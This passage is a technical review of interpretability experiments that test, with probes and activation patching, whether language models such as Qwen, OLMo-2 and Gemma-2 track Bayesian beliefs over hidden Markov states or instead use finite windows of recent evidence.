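The main patching tests compared two HMMs with four states and four symbols. The slow one has a second eigenvalue of 0.9 and noisy symbols, so good predictions require combining many of them. The fast one has a second eigenvalue of 0.5, and each symbol nearly identifies the hidden state.

In both cases, all three patches could change Qwen's prediction to the one implied by the donor's exact belief. But in the slow HMM, patches in layers 0 to 2 failed, although the probe could already read the belief there. Even replacing the whole vector there had little effect. Patching the last position does not change the earlier positions, so later layers can gather the original evidence from them again. The belief that the probe read in the early layers therefore did not determine the output.

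Patching the belief in a late layer may succeed simply because it changes the next-symbol prediction directly. Dai and colleagues found that the late layers already encode probabilities for the valid symbols. With four states and four symbols, the exact belief and the exact next-symbol prediction generally determine each other, as they do for Mess3.

OLMo-2-1B gave a more extreme result. A probe could read the exact belief from its activations, but no patch produced the right prediction, not even a full one. A full patch after the last layer always transfers the donor's prediction, so its failure means that the model's ordinary predictions disagree with exact inference. OLMo-2-1B does predict these sequences poorly.

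### Evidence for a finite window

Dai and colleagues ran the same tests with the states of the other algorithms. A prediction from the last symbol alone was easy to read in both HMMs. Patching this prediction worked almost as well as patching the exact belief in the fast HMM, but had essentially no effect in the slow one. So Qwen doesn't rely on the last symbol alone when older symbols matter.

Across both HMMs, a linear predictor with a four-symbol window had the strongest effect of the candidates that learn from the prompt. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't carry out optimal iterative inference. They think the models learn finite-window approximations by something like gradient descent, even where longer memory would lower the loss.

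The ranking of the candidates is weaker support for this than it seems. The window predictor's "state" is its prediction for the next symbol, so patching it tests whether a prediction is present, not how the model arrived at it. The success score compares the patched output with each algorithm's prediction, so an algorithm that agrees more often with Qwen's normal output can score higher even when the patches work equally well. The ranking therefore partly repeats the comparison of outputs. The window predictor ranks above the last-symbol and spectral predictors, but not above the exact belief, which steered the output as well.

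The tests can distinguish a window of four observations from a running belief only in the slow HMM, where 66% of an old difference in belief survives four transitions without new evidence. In the fast HMM, only 6% survives, so the two candidates are nearly the same. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) uses this similarity to speed up inference by computing beliefs from short stretches of recent observations.

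The evidence for gradient descent is even weaker. If the model fits a predictor to its context, the fitted weights should be somewhere in its activations. Dai and colleagues trained probes to recover these weights, and the errors were smallest in the early and late layers. But the weights vary less between sequences as the context grows, so a small error may mean only that the probe has learned their average. Dai and colleagues got the target weights by solving ridge regression directly, so they didn't test for successive steps of gradient descent. They also didn't patch the fitted weights.

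A less prominent experiment by Dai and colleagues bears more directly on BP. They patched several neighbouring positions at once and left the last one untouched. If the model passes a running belief from each position to the next, there should be a layer at which replacing the vector just before the last position changes the prediction considerably. In the two-state HMM, if the model has seen four 1s and we replace the third position's belief with the one that follows three 2s, the probability of another 1 should fall from 0.722 to 0.447. In Qwen, patching only the position just before the last had almost no effect, but patching the four to six positions before the last was often enough to transfer the donor's prediction, especially when the symbols were noisy.

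This result fits a model that gathers evidence directly from several recent positions. It counts against strict belief propagation, in which all older evidence arrives through the nearest neighbour. It doesn't show that each gathered vector contains only a single symbol. Each vector could hold its own belief, and replacing one could make little difference because the last position averages over several.

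The size of the window remains uncertain, but a test on selected sequences could settle it. Suppose two hidden states persist with probability 0.95 and each emits its own symbol with probability 0.7. This HMM also has an eigenvalue of 0.9. After a long run of 1s followed by 1, 2, 1, 2, the exact probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.580. The best predictor with a window of four gives 0.485, which makes 2 more likely. Testing the model on many such sequences, each after enough context for it to learn the tables, would show whether it uses evidence from before the last four symbols.

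### A one-layer model trained on a single HMM

Dai and colleagues also trained small transformers, each on a single HMM, so the transformers did not have to learn the HMM's tables from the prompt. For an HMM with three states, one layer with one attention head was enough, and networks with up to 24 layers reached about the same loss. Under strict BP, extra layers should help as long as they bring in useful older evidence, so this result favours a method that gathers the evidence in a single layer.

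Attention concentrated on about the last six symbols. A linear readout predicted poorly before attention, but afterward it was about as accurate as the best linear predictor with a finite window. The network's final outputs had a cosine similarity of about 1.0 with those of a table with an entry for every combination of recent symbols, while the linear predictor's similarity to them fell to about 0.97 for longer windows. This suggests that attention collects separate contributions from recent symbols and the feed-forward block combines them non-linearly.

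The Mess3 networks split the computation in the same way. A sum of corrections that fade with distance would also look like a finite window, because symbols beyond the sixth would contribute little. So the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish a fixed window from such a sum.

Attention reached further back as the transitions became more random, which fits neither account well. Dai and colleagues attribute the longer reach to slower forgetting, but in their main experiments more random transitions go with faster forgetting. Attention also reached further back when the symbols were noisier, as expected.

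### Sequential or pooled updating in a fine-tuned model

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared two orders of updating in versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the user prefers. The hidden variable is how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. It stays the same throughout, so the factor graph is a star. The model can either pool all the rounds at once or update a belief after each round.

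One version learned to imitate the recommendations of an exact Bayesian observer and agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Linear probes could read the model's belief about the user from the middle layers onwards. To test whether the model used this belief, Tsvilodub and colleagues mixed in average activations from conversations with users who had a strong preference.

Editing one position in one layer had no effect, but editing 33 positions across eight layers often changed the recommendation to the one the new belief implied. These edits scored 0.77, averaged equally over cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same. Random changes of the same size did almost nothing. In the upper layers, the belief was still readable but edits no longer worked, the reverse of the pattern in Qwen's early layers. Another version, which had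 learned from the users' actual choices, also had readable beliefs, but the same edits scored only 0.52, close to chance.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then blocked parts of the attention. When information could flow only as pooling requires, agreement with the observer fell from 84% to 68%. When it could flow only from one round to the next, agreement fell to 56%. This suggests that the model depends more on pooling than on a running belief, though neither alone explains its normal performance. But the model had never trained with blocked attention, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar restriction.

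### Searching ordinary text for beliefs

In ordinary text, the hidden variables and their values are unknown, so nobody can compute the exact beliefs to compare with a model's activations. Levinson therefore searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, as a belief over three or four states would. The search produced 13 candidates.

Such a shape can arise without a belief, for example if each feature covers a different part of it. Levinson therefore tested whether a position within the shape predicts the next word better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Steering the activations towards a corner gave less support, with success scores between 0.118 and 0.419 for the candidates and between 0.150 and 0.358 for the random groups.

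Only one candidate passed the prediction test and also steered better than every random group. It seems to distinguish first, second and third person, although one of its three corners had no recognisable meaning. Without a known hidden variable, these tests can't show whether the coordinates follow Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

### Planting a hidden variable

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) solved this problem by adding a hidden variable to text. A teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, generated ordinary-looking documents while Jerpelea steered it by adding one of eight vectors, taken from unrelated features of the model, to its activations. The choice of vector is the hidden variable, and its eight states form a ring. After each token, the state stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasts about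 20 tokens on average.

Jerpelea had the teacher reread the text without steering before each new token. Past states could thus affect the next token only through the visible text. This makes it possible to compute exact beliefs with a version of the forward recursion. If T is the transition table and p_j is the teacher's next-token distribution under state j, the belief is

$$b_t(j)\propto p_j(x_t\mid x_{<t})\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}$$

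The only change from an ordinary HMM is that the emission probabilities depend on the preceding text. Jerpelea calls this calculation the optimal observer. It identifies the correct state only 76.2% of the time because a single token gives little information about the state.

A student transformer with 12 layers and 110 million parameters then learned next-token prediction on 400,000 such documents, about 102 million tokens. It never saw the states or the teacher's probabilities. Two control students learned from text by the same teacher. One used text generated without steering. The other used steered text in which the state stayed the same as often as in the first student's documents, but jumped to any of the other seven states when it changed.

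Jerpelea tested all three students on documents from the ring, using linear probes for the optimal observer's beliefs. At the ring student's best layer, the probe reached an R² of 0.49, and the state it rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time. For the random-jump student, the figures were 0.41 and about 52%. The R² was low for the student trained on unsteered text, but the probe still identified the state more often than chance, presumably because the eight features also occur in ordinary text.

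Most of the ring student's score therefore doesn't depend on the order of the states. The random-jump student had learned to recognise the same eight influences and could pool the evidence for them. The remaining difference of 0.08 in R² may come from the ring's transition table. Jerpelea supports this by finding that the two students scored the same on the part of each document before the first change of state, where information about neighbouring states helps little. But documents from the two processes also look alike there, so the random-jump student may do worse later partly because the ring's sequences are less like its training data.

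The arrangement of the states inside the student is further evidence that it learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, again using only text before the first change, so that traces of a previous state couldn't make neighbours look similar. A circle in the correct order explained 38% of the differences between the eight averages, the most of any of the 2,520 possible orders. For both controls, the correct order was unremarkable. The effect is modest, since a circle in an arbitrary order explains 29% (two-sevenths) of the differences on average.

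The student thus learned something about a hidden variable that it never observed, in text much closer to natural language than the output of Mess3. But Jerpelea ran no causal tests, so the student might not use the belief that the probe decodes. One could test this by moving the student's activations along the probe's directions and comparing the change in its predictions with the teacher's distributions for the new belief.

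The scores for separate layers don't show how the student combines its evidence either. Under strict BP, evidence moves one token per layer, so the student's 12 layers could use only the last 12 tokens. Jerpelea estimates that each token carries 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so 12 tokens supply roughly 0.6 to 1.2 nats, while identifying one of eight equally likely states takes 2.08 nats. Running the optimal observer on only the last 12 tokens would show how accurate strict BP could be. If the student did better, it would have to be gathering evidence from more than one token away in a single layer.
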